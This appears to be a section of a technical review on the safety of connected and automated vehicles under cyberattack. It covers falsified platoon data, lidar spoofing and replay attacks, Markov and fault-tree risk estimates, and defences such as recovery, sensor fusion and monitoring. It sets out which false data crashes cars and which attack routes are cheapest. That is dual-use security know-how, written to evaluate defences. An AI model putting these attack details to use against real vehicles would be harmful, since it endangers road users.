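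The published formula explains the crash. Apart from a small oscillation, the reported position is wrong by 1.59 × A × t metres. If t counts from the start of the simulation, as the study's conference slides indicate, car 1 appears to be 3.8 metres further back than it really is when the attack begins, and 11 metres further back after 86 seconds. By then, a controller that keeps the apparent gap at 11 metres has reduced the real gap to zero. The initial jump of 3.8 metres would make the attack easier to notice than the team intended.

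Falsifying the commands to a car has a more limited effect than falsifying its reports. In *Severity of attacks in a vehicle platoon by model-based simulation*, Bernardeschi, Lettieri and colleagues added a constant A to the acceleration command for car 1. The gap to the leader shrank by about 25.4 metres per unit of A, so A = 0.08 brought car 1 about two metres closer, where it stayed. The controller above would give nearly the same value, because its last term cancels the false command once the gap has shrunk by A/0.04, or 25A. The cars behind kept their normal gaps because car 1 still reported its position truthfully. Car 1 hit the leader only when A exceeded 0.4, which fits this calculation, since 25 × 0.4 equals the simulation's ten-metre gap.

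#### The questions and the answers

The Pisa team asked UPPAAL for three probabilities, all for the first ten seconds of an attack on car 1:

- that the gap between the leader and car 1 is wrong by more than 15% (1.65 metres) at least once
- that the gap between car 1 and car 2 is wrong by more than 15% at least once
- that all three gaps stay within 15% throughout

The results depend on A, and the study shows them only as curves. Very small values of A did not affect the platoon's safety by this measure, and the curve for all three gaps agreed with those for the separate pairs.

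None of these is a collision probability. A nine-metre gap violates the 15% limit even if no vehicles collide, and a slowly shrinking gap may stay within the limit for ten seconds and still end in a collision a minute later. A gap that is too wide also counts as a violation, although only the shrinking gap led to a crash in the simulations. Bernardeschi and colleagues propose the first two probabilities mainly as a guide for detecting attacks, since they show how quickly the gaps move outside the limit.

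### Estimating a probability from repeated runs

UPPAAL estimated these probabilities by statistical model checking. It runs the simulation many times with different random choices and counts the runs in which the stated condition holds. It adds runs until the confidence interval, the range of probabilities compatible with the count, is narrow enough. The Pisa team chose a 95% confidence level, which means that the method should produce an interval containing the model's true probability in at least 95% of cases.

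The Möbius solver, by contrast, works from equations, so its answers have no sampling error, however rare accidents are. But it requires a finite set of states and exponentially distributed delays. Positions and speeds in the Pisa platoon change continuously, so the model doesn't have a finite set of states unless the analyst greatly simplifies it.

In a later study without attacks, *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026) simulated four vehicles for 300 seconds per run. On dry asphalt, all 138 runs were free of collisions. Based on these runs, UPPAAL reported with 97% confidence that the probability of a safe run is at least 0.97. This lower limit is the value of p for which p¹³⁸ = 0.015, which is half of the 3% left over from the 97% confidence level.

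This result still allows a 3% chance of a collision every five minutes, or about one collision every 2.7 hours. The team would need about five million collision-free runs to show in the same way that the platoon has no more than one accident per 100,000 hours. Probabilities nearer 50% take more than 138 runs to estimate, but fewer than five million. On ice, with a desired distance of 15 metres and limited engine torque, 459 of 1,271 runs (36%) were collision-free. A standard calculation gives a 97% interval of roughly 33% to 39%, although the paper prints 30% to 36%.

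Rare attacks cause the same difficulty because, as Bernardeschi and colleagues acknowledge, an attack with a very small probability might not occur in any run. The analyst can avoid this by starting an attack in every run and supplying the attack rate separately. For example, if 30% of attacked runs ended in a collision and attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, they would cause 0.00003 collisions per hour. Statistical model checking would then supply one number for a Markov model, as a crash test could.

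### Why queues and delays are not accident probabilities

*Assessment of System-Level Cyber Attack Vulnerability for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Comert, Chowdhury and Nicol, 2020) uses a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram into which Dai later converted a fault tree. The network connects possible attacks, such as false certificates or a flood of messages, to the radio units of ten vehicles in a platoon. The impact on each unit can be none, low, medium, high or critical.

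The network gives a single unit a 94.6% chance of no impact and a 5.4% chance of low impact. For the tenth unit in the platoon, the figures are 94.2% and 5.8%. The team converted ratings from earlier literature into input probabilities by drawing random values within assumed ranges. The results have no time period, so an analyst cannot convert the 5.8% into an hourly rate.

The team then simulated the effect of such impacts on traffic, using four platoons of ten vehicles on a 1.85 km stretch of road. The average delay per vehicle was 0.46 seconds without an attack. It rose by 57%, to 0.72 seconds, when the attack changed the transmitted speed by about 5 km/h, and to 8.3 seconds, with 13 stops, when the change averaged 40 km/h. In a separate simulation of 25 junctions, attacks on traffic signals increased delays by 4% if the signals had backup sensors and by 17% if they did not.

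These results are useful to a road operator, but they don't show how likely an accident is, because the simulations measured lost time and queues, not collisions. Delay is also a poor measure of danger. A platoon that slows down and widens its gaps loses time but may become safer. False data that makes a car speed up can cause a crash without causing any delay beforehand.

### How false data affects a line of cars

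Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated both jammed and falsified messages. Nine cars drove in a single lane at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). The attacker controlled the fifth car's radio link and sensors, so that car had no correct information to fall back on.

| Attack on car 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Cars ahead appear 80 m further away | Car 5 hits car 4, 53 s after the attack begins |
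| Cars ahead disappear from its data | Car 5 hits car 4, 43 s after the attack begins |
| Cars ahead appear to drive at a tenth of their speed | No collision; car 6 reaches the 600 m mark 3.9 s late |
| Forced braking at 2 m/s² for 10 s | No collision; car 6 reaches the 600 m mark 11.4 s late |

Each car considers up to three cars ahead, calculates a suitable acceleration for each, and chooses the lowest. This rule makes collisions harder to cause, because an attacker must falsify the data on all three cars (an AND gate), as Silwal and colleagues did, to make the car speed up dangerously. It also makes delays easier to cause, because false data on any one of the three is enough to slow the car (an OR gate).

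Silwal and colleagues conclude that attacks causing acceleration are more dangerous than attacks causing braking. This is probably true for a platoon of automated cars, but their simulation exaggerates the difference because it leaves out reaction time. In the simulation, the cars behind start braking immediately, so sudden braking is much less dangerous than in the earlier phantom-object example, where a human driver needed 1.5 seconds to react.

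Whether a disturbance grows into a collision also depends on which cars the attacker controls. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, placed ten vehicles on a 300-metre ring road, some driven by simulated humans and some by adaptive cruise control. The attacks lasted 30 seconds. In one of them, the affected cars received data at least six seconds old about the car ahead. Three attacked cars caused no collision when normal cars separated them, but when two of the three were neighbours, a collision followed within 26 seconds, for both electric and combustion-engine cars. The normal cars apparently damped the disturbance before it reached the next attacked car.

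Other attacks did not follow this pattern. Making a car respond to a more distant vehicle, as if those in between did not exist, led to a collision even when it was the only car attacked. The collision happened after 3 seconds with electric cars and 29 seconds with combustion cars. Giving cars current data meant for another vehicle caused no collisions. Old data had caused collisions on its own, but not when combined with this attack. Li and colleagues suggest that the two errors partly cancel out. They report whether and when each attack led to a collision, as well as measures of speed and spacing, but do not estimate collision probabilities.

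If an attack succeeds only when at least two neighbouring cars are compromised, one shared false message is more dangerous than separate attacks on individual cars. Suppose an attacker compromises each of ten cars on a ring independently, with an illustrative probability of 1%. The probability of compromising at least two neighbours is then about 0.1%. If a single roadside message instead has a 1% chance of deceiving all ten cars, that probability rises to 1%, although the average number of compromised cars is the same.

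## Which defences the models support

To compare defences, an analyst changes the number that each one affects and recalculates the accident probability. That number is the probability of a basic event in a fault tree, or the rate or probability of a transition in a Markov model. In a Markov model, the analyst changes one transition at a time before trying combinations.

### Importance measures

Reliability engineers rank basic events with importance measures. The best known is Birnbaum importance, which Basgöze and colleagues define as the difference between two probabilities:

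importance of e = P(top event if e occurs) − P(top event if e does not occur)

For independent events, this is also the derivative of the top event's probability with respect to e's probability, as *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) notes. Multiplying it by e's probability gives how much the top event's probability would fall if a perfect defence removed e.

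The table applies this to the earlier collision tree, using its illustrative probabilities. It compares a monitor that has its own sensor with one that uses raw data from the perception system's camera and lidar.

| Basic event | Own sensor: Birnbaum importance | Own sensor: collisions prevented by removing the event | Shared data: Birnbaum importance | Shared data: collisions prevented by removing the event |
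|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the hazard (0.05) | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Lidar misses the hazard (0.02) | 0.0005 | 50% | 0.0005 | 1% |
| Monitor fails (0.01) | 0.002 | 100% | 0.001 | 1% |
| Attack hides the object from both sensors (0.001) | 0.01 | 50% | 1 | 99% |

A monitor that never failed accidentally would prevent every collision if it had its own sensor, because every collision then requires the monitor to fail. If it shared sensors with the perception system, it would prevent only 1% of collisions, because the attack would deceive it without any accidental failure.

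The most useful change, giving the monitor its own sensor, is not in the table because it changes the fault tree's gates without removing a basic event. In the earlier comparison of designs, it cut the collision probability by 98%. An analyst therefore has to compare whole designs as well as single events.

Birnbaum importance also ignores how likely the event itself is. An attack with an importance of 1 keeps that value even if it happens once in a century, so the measure alone cannot justify spending money on a defence. The percentages of collisions prevented by each defence also cannot simply be added together. With a separate monitor sensor, perfecting both the camera and the lidar prevents 50% of collisions, the same as perfecting one, because their misses belong to the same cut set. Perfecting one of them and stopping the attack prevents all collisions.

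If the events are not independent, the difference between the two probabilities no longer measures what a defence would achieve. Suppose fog often prevents both the camera and the lidar from detecting hazards. Collisions will be much more common when the camera misses a hazard, but a better camera would not improve the lidar's detection in fog. *Causal Bayesian Networks* compares fault trees with a causal network, which can calculate the effect of changing an event, not just of observing it.

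In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand covers six importance measures and warns that the literature does not always define them consistently. For example, "risk reduction worth" may mean a difference or a ratio, so anyone presenting a ranking should state which it uses.

### Defences grouped by the quantity they change

| Quantity | Defences | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of successful attacks | Authentication of messages; secure boot, which starts only software with a valid signature | Fewer attempts succeed |
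| Probability of overlooking a hazard | Different types of sensor; fusion that does not depend on one of them | An attack on one sensor hides fewer objects |
| Duration of blindness | Checks that detect false or missing data | The vehicle stops using the attacked sensor sooner |
| Monitor failure rate | Rules that other software cannot overwrite; separate sensors | An attack on the rest of the vehicle leaves the monitor working |
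| Recovery rate | Restart from a clean copy; fallback mode; safe stop | Each compromise lasts for less time |

In *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)*, Noruzoliaee and Nazari (2025) argue that defences should keep a system working under attack instead of relying on prevention alone. They distinguish response, which limits the danger while the system is compromised, from recovery, which restores normal service. A fallback mode can serve as a response by making a compromised car drive slowly, which lowers the accident rate during the compromise, or as a recovery by switching to a clean controller, which ends the compromise.

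### Prevention and recovery compared

The next table gives illustrative accident probabilities at 100 hours. It uses the four-state chain from the earlier recalculation of the study by Kosari and colleagues, in which attacks succeed every 20 hours on average and recovery takes 10,000 hours. One column assumes that an attack makes the monitor ten times worse on hazards detected on time. The other assumes that an attack makes all failures of both perception and the monitor ten times worse, including the duration of blindness.

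| Defence | Attack on the monitor | Attack on perception and the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 73% |
| Half as many attacks succeed | 11.4% | 61% |
| Recovery within an hour on average | 2.7% | 9.4% |
| Both defences | 2.3% | 5.9% |
| No attack | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Halving the success of attacks helps little because it only postpones the first compromise, from 20 hours to 40 on average, and the vehicle then stays compromised for more than a year. Over 100 hours, it cuts the time spent compromised from 80 hours to 63. Recovery in an hour instead cuts it to less than five hours. The difference between the two defences grows on longer journeys. For the attack on the monitor, the accident probability at 1,000 hours is 18% without an attack and 83% with an attack and no defence. It is 82% with attack success halved and 24% with fast recovery.

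This comparison favours recovery, however, because it compares a twofold improvement in prevention with a 10,000-fold improvement in recovery. If a is the rate of successful attacks and r is the recovery rate, the vehicle is compromised for a share a/(a + r) of the time in the long run. That share depends only on the ratio a/r, so making successful attacks 10,000 times rarer would work at least as well, giving 2.0% at 100 hours. Doubling the recovery rate would leave the figure at 13.8%.

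Recovery is therefore the more practical defence. A restart may take minutes, while nobody can show that a defence stops all but one in 10,000 of the attacks that now succeed, some of which exploit undiscovered flaws. Once recovery is fast, prevention becomes worthwhile again. The share of time compromised is then close to a/r, so halving the number of successful attacks roughly halves the risk they add, from 0.7 to 0.4 percentage points in the monitor column.

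### What fast recovery depends on

The Markov model measures recovery time from the moment of compromise, but a real vehicle can recover only after something has detected the attack. If one in ten compromises goes unnoticed and lasts 10,000 hours, while the rest end within an hour on average, the accident probability for the attack on the monitor rises from 2.7% to about 5.6%.

A restart can remove malicious code without closing the flaw that let it in. In the model, the next successful attack comes an average of 20 hours after a recovery. If an attacker who knows the flaw needs only one hour, the vehicle is compromised half the time after the first attack, and the accident probability is about 8%. Recovery therefore needs a repair as well as a restart, or a fallback mode that keeps the vulnerable connection closed until someone fixes the flaw.

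In *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, Badr and Al Maruf (2025) address the same problem in other industries. They describe architectures that recover compromised parts of systems such as power grids. They build on research into tuning recovery times and seek to guarantee safety under multiple attacks. For a road vehicle, such a guarantee would also have to cover the surrounding traffic while the vehicle recovers.

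#### A separate safety loop

In *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues propose a version of the two-controller design that Hasuo describes for RSS. The simple backup controller belongs to a separate safety loop with its own sensors. If diagnostics detect a failure in this loop, the main controller carries out the emergency manoeuvre. In their simulation, the car ahead braked harder than the following car, and the backup controller took over in time to avoid a collision.

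The safety loop uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, and needs at least two of them to work. If each fails independently with probability q, sensing fails with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is about 0.0003 for an illustrative q of 0.01. A single attack that deceives two sensors would be a common cause of failure. If that attack had a probability of 0.001, it would raise the probability of sensing failure to about 0.0013, more than four times as high.

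Forrai and colleagues describe three emergency manoeuvres: stopping in the current lane, stopping in the emergency lane, and driving slowly along the emergency lane to the nearest garage. The last two require the vehicle to know where it is and what is around it. If sensing or positioning fails, which an attack on the sensors can cause, the vehicle has to stop in its current lane, where it blocks traffic.

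The Markov model assigns no accident risk to these emergency stops. With recovery in an hour, about five compromises occur in 100 hours. If each leads to an emergency stop and one stop in 1,000 causes an accident, the accident probability rises from 2.7% to 3.2%. False alarms could increase it much more. One per hour would add 100 stops and bring the probability to about 12%, close to the 13.8% with no defence. A detector that triggers emergency stops therefore needs a measured false-alarm rate as well as a measured detection rate.

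UC Santa Cruz (2024) argues that efficient and secure recovery from attacks needs more research, and that fail-safe behaviour has to adapt to changing and unpredicted conditions. Of the manoeuvres above, for example, stopping in the lane is reasonable on a slow city street but dangerous on a motorway.

### Sensor defences in *What Would Trojans Do?*

Prevention and recovery act on the whole vehicle. *What Would Trojans Do?* tests defences inside the perception system, against an attacker who has hidden malicious code in the lidar but cannot reach the camera or the main computer. The attacker can change measured distances, but the data must keep the format and timing that the vehicle expects. The study tests five attacks:

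- **False object:** the lidar reports an object that is not there.
- **Forward replay:** the lidar repeats earlier data.
- **Reverse replay:** the lidar repeats earlier data backwards, so a car that was moving away seems to approach.
- **Object removal:** background replaces a real object.
- **Translation:** a real object appears nearer or further away along the same line of sight.

Translation is hard to detect with an ordinary camera image because the object stays in the same place in the picture and only its distance changes.

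The team tested two of the attacks in a simulator on a version of Baidu's Apollo driving software that combines camera and lidar. A false object caused unnecessary emergency braking, and reverse replay made the car hit a stopped vehicle.

#### How the two defences work

Tracking software gives each object a score, which rises when a measurement matches the object's expected movement and falls when a sensor that should detect the object does not. Ordinary fusion adds the evidence from the camera and the lidar, so a strong lidar signal can outweigh the camera's failure to detect the object. Suppose the camera detects 90% of real cars. Each image without the car then lowers the score by 2.3, the size of ln(1 − 0.9). If each false lidar measurement adds 3, the score still rises by 0.7 each time, and the software treats the false object as real.

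The *sensor-disagreement monitor* keeps a separate score for each sensor and rejects an object when the scores differ too much. In the example, the difference grows by 5.3 each time, so the monitor soon rejects the phantom. Despite its name, it is not part of the vehicle's safety monitor.

The other defence, *track-to-track fusion*, estimates distance from the camera image as well as from lidar. The software tracks objects in three dimensions separately for each sensor, then combines the tracks. This defence can therefore detect the translation attack, in which camera and lidar give the same direction for an object but different distances.

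#### Results

The team replayed 36 scenes from the KITTI recordings and 135 from nuScenes, another public driving dataset. The team counted a scene as unsafe if the attack changed the number of objects the vehicle classified as dangerous under the RSS rules. Each cell gives the share of unsafe scenes for KITTI, then nuScenes.

| Attack | Lidar only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with disagreement monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
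|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97%, 100% | 56%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 3%, 2% |
| Forward replay | 33%, 31% | 44%, 31% | 28%, 17% | 8%, 2% |
| Reverse replay | 36%, 32% | 44%, 23% | 17%, 14% | 14%, 2% |
| Object removal | 5%, 5% | 5%, 14% | 5%, 4% | 0%, 3% |
| Translation | 65%, 67% | 60%, 57% | 35%, 41% | 0%, 1% |

Track-to-track fusion has the lowest rate in every row. The paper's introduction gives rates under 20% for false objects with the disagreement monitor and under 5% for all attacks with track-to-track fusion, but the full results go up to 25% and 14% respectively.

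These percentages cover only false danger, in which the vehicle perceives a threat that does not exist. They leave out cases where the vehicle misses a real threat. Object removal therefore appears almost harmless, although hiding a pedestrian is probably the most dangerous of the five attacks. The paper acknowledges this gap and calls for simulator tests.

Its figures suggest that the defences can cause the system to miss more real objects. Under object removal on KITTI, ordinary fusion missed 0.06 more objects per frame than without an attack. The disagreement monitor missed 0.42 more and track-to-track fusion 0.43 more, about seven times the increase for ordinary fusion. Both defences delete an object that only one sensor reports, because they treat it as fake. If an attacker erases a real car from the lidar data, the camera still detects it, but the defence then deletes the car.

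In a fault tree, ordinary fusion is an AND gate because it misses a hazard only if both sensors miss it. Requiring both sensors to agree turns this into an OR gate, because a miss by either sensor is enough. With the collision tree's miss probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, this requirement raises the probability of a miss from 0.001 to 0.069, even without an attack. The real defences act only on persistent disagreement, so they should add fewer misses, but track-to-track fusion still missed more objects than the other designs when there was no attack.

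In the Markov model, these defences lower the rate of false hazards but can raise the probability of overlooking a real one. When the sensors disagree, it might be safer for the vehicle to keep the detected object and slow down gently until they agree. That would limit the harm from a phantom and still leave the vehicle time to stop for a real car. The study did not test this approach, so this suggestion is a judgement.

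### Monitoring and fallback in the SCORE case study

*An autonomous vehicle in a connected environment* (Hutzler, Klaudel and colleagues, 2024) examines which routes an attacker could take through a whole vehicle. Its tool, SCORE, uses a plan of the hardware and software to find the cheapest sequence of steps to a chosen target. The example car can steer and control its speed in some situations while a human driver stays ready to take over. The plan also includes the manufacturer, the dealership, the internet and the driver's phone.

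SCORE represents each of 59 software components, including the attackers, as an automaton with four states: working, unavailable, sending bad data, or running malware. Experts assign each step an abstract cost, where a higher cost means a less likely attack, and an attack's total cost is the sum of its steps. A carmaker would accept the risk if the lowest-cost attack totalled at least 80 for theft or sabotage of the driver assistance, and at least 40 for disturbing the driver.

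The lowest-cost attack listed against the brakes had a cost of exactly 80, which left no margin. It went through a proxy, a program that passes data between the car and the outside world. The team therefore added monitoring to three proxies. Getting past the monitoring unnoticed adds 30 to an attack's cost. A detected attempt triggers a fallback, which disconnects the car from outside communication or, for one proxy, switches off only internet entertainment.

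The table gives the published costs for an attacker on the internet.

| Target | Through the proxy, before | Through the proxy, after | Through the dealership, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake control | 80 | 110 | 105 |
| Driver-assistance decisions | 85 | 115 | 105 |
| Door locks and starting (theft) | 95 | 125 | 105 |

The dealership route opens when a mechanic plugs the car into a diagnostic device. It bypasses the monitored proxies, so the cost of reaching the brakes rises by 25 instead of 30. An attacker already inside the dealership can prepare a theft at a cost of 90, with or without monitoring. Another unprotected route leads through a connected phone to the multimedia player, at a cost of 45.

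Some published totals don't equal the sum of their steps. The steps of the dealership attacks add up to 100 for the brakes and driver assistance and 115 for theft, and those of the monitored route to the multimedia player add up to 75, not the published 95. These differences don't change the main finding that a stronger defence on one route makes the route with the next-lowest total decisive.

An attacker can also target the fallback, forcing the car to disconnect with an effort of 50, because triggering the monitoring takes no more effort than the original attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences. It exceeds the limit of 40 for disturbing a driver but not the limit of 80 for sabotage. Losing the connection may be a nuisance for a car driving alone but could be dangerous for one in a closely spaced platoon. Hutzler and colleagues note that SCORE does not consider whether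 the car is moving.

Redundant sensors also raised the cost of an attack. To create a false scene, an attacker had to steal a network key, take over a proxy and falsify data from two sensors at once, for a total cost of 110. Analysts can use these costs, like the attack-defence index discussed earlier, to rank weaknesses but not to predict accidents per hour.

### Protect the monitor first, or spread the defences?

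The monitor is the last barrier for almost every hazard, and it is small enough to verify. If an attack makes all the failures of perception and the monitor ten times worse, the accident probability at 100 hours is 73%, as in the earlier table. Putting the monitor out of the attacker's reach lowers that probability to 13%, and adding recovery within an hour lowers it to 2.7%.

But protecting perception instead of the monitor lowers the 73% to 15%, almost the same result as protecting the monitor. The effects of the two compromises multiply, so removing either one eliminates most of the risk. As the earlier recalculation showed, which one matters more depends on the unmeasured danger of missed hazards.

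Kosari and colleagues warn that protecting against only some vulnerability modes may be insufficient, even if the monitor becomes very reliable and tolerates intrusions. They suggest studying combined attacks to decide how to divide a limited budget. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) offers a method for part of this problem. Earlier trees assigned costs only to the attacker's actions. The method also assigns costs to defences, to find the best trade-offs between what the defender spends and what the attacker then needs. In the SCORE example, this calculation could show whether additional money should go to the proxies or the dealership.

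The strongest reason to start with the monitor is the benefit of giving it a separate sensor. In the collision tree, a monitor with a separate sensor works in 99% of cases, so it prevents 99% of the collisions that the attack would cause with shared data, however often the attack happens. The separate sensor must resist the attack, so a second lidar of the same model would be a poor choice. Protecting the monitor's stored rules is also necessary, but it achieves little if the monitor applies correct rules to false distances.

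After that, the results favour fast recovery and an independent check on perception over further improvements to the monitor. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) likewise recommends hardening individual components and adding safeguards that stop weaknesses spreading between connected systems. It bases this on the close links between vehicles, networks, cloud services and infrastructure, not on a comparison of accident probabilities.

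The table separates the recommendations by the kind of support they have.

| Recommendation | Support | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the monitor its own sensor | Fault-tree calculation with illustrative probabilities | An attack that deceives the extra sensor too |
| Recover within about an hour | Markov calculation with assumed attack and accident rates | Undetected attacks, rapid reinfection or frequent false alarms |
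| Compare camera and lidar tracks | Experiments on recorded driving, for false danger only | Real objects that the defence deletes |
| Monitor the proxies and secure the dealership | Route calculation with costs set by experts | Different costs or a missing route |
| Use authentication and secure boot | Engineering judgement; none of these models includes a measured effect on attack success | Attacks through the sensors, which need no access to the software |
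| Slow down gently when sensors disagree | Engineering judgement | Simulator tests with real and phantom objects |
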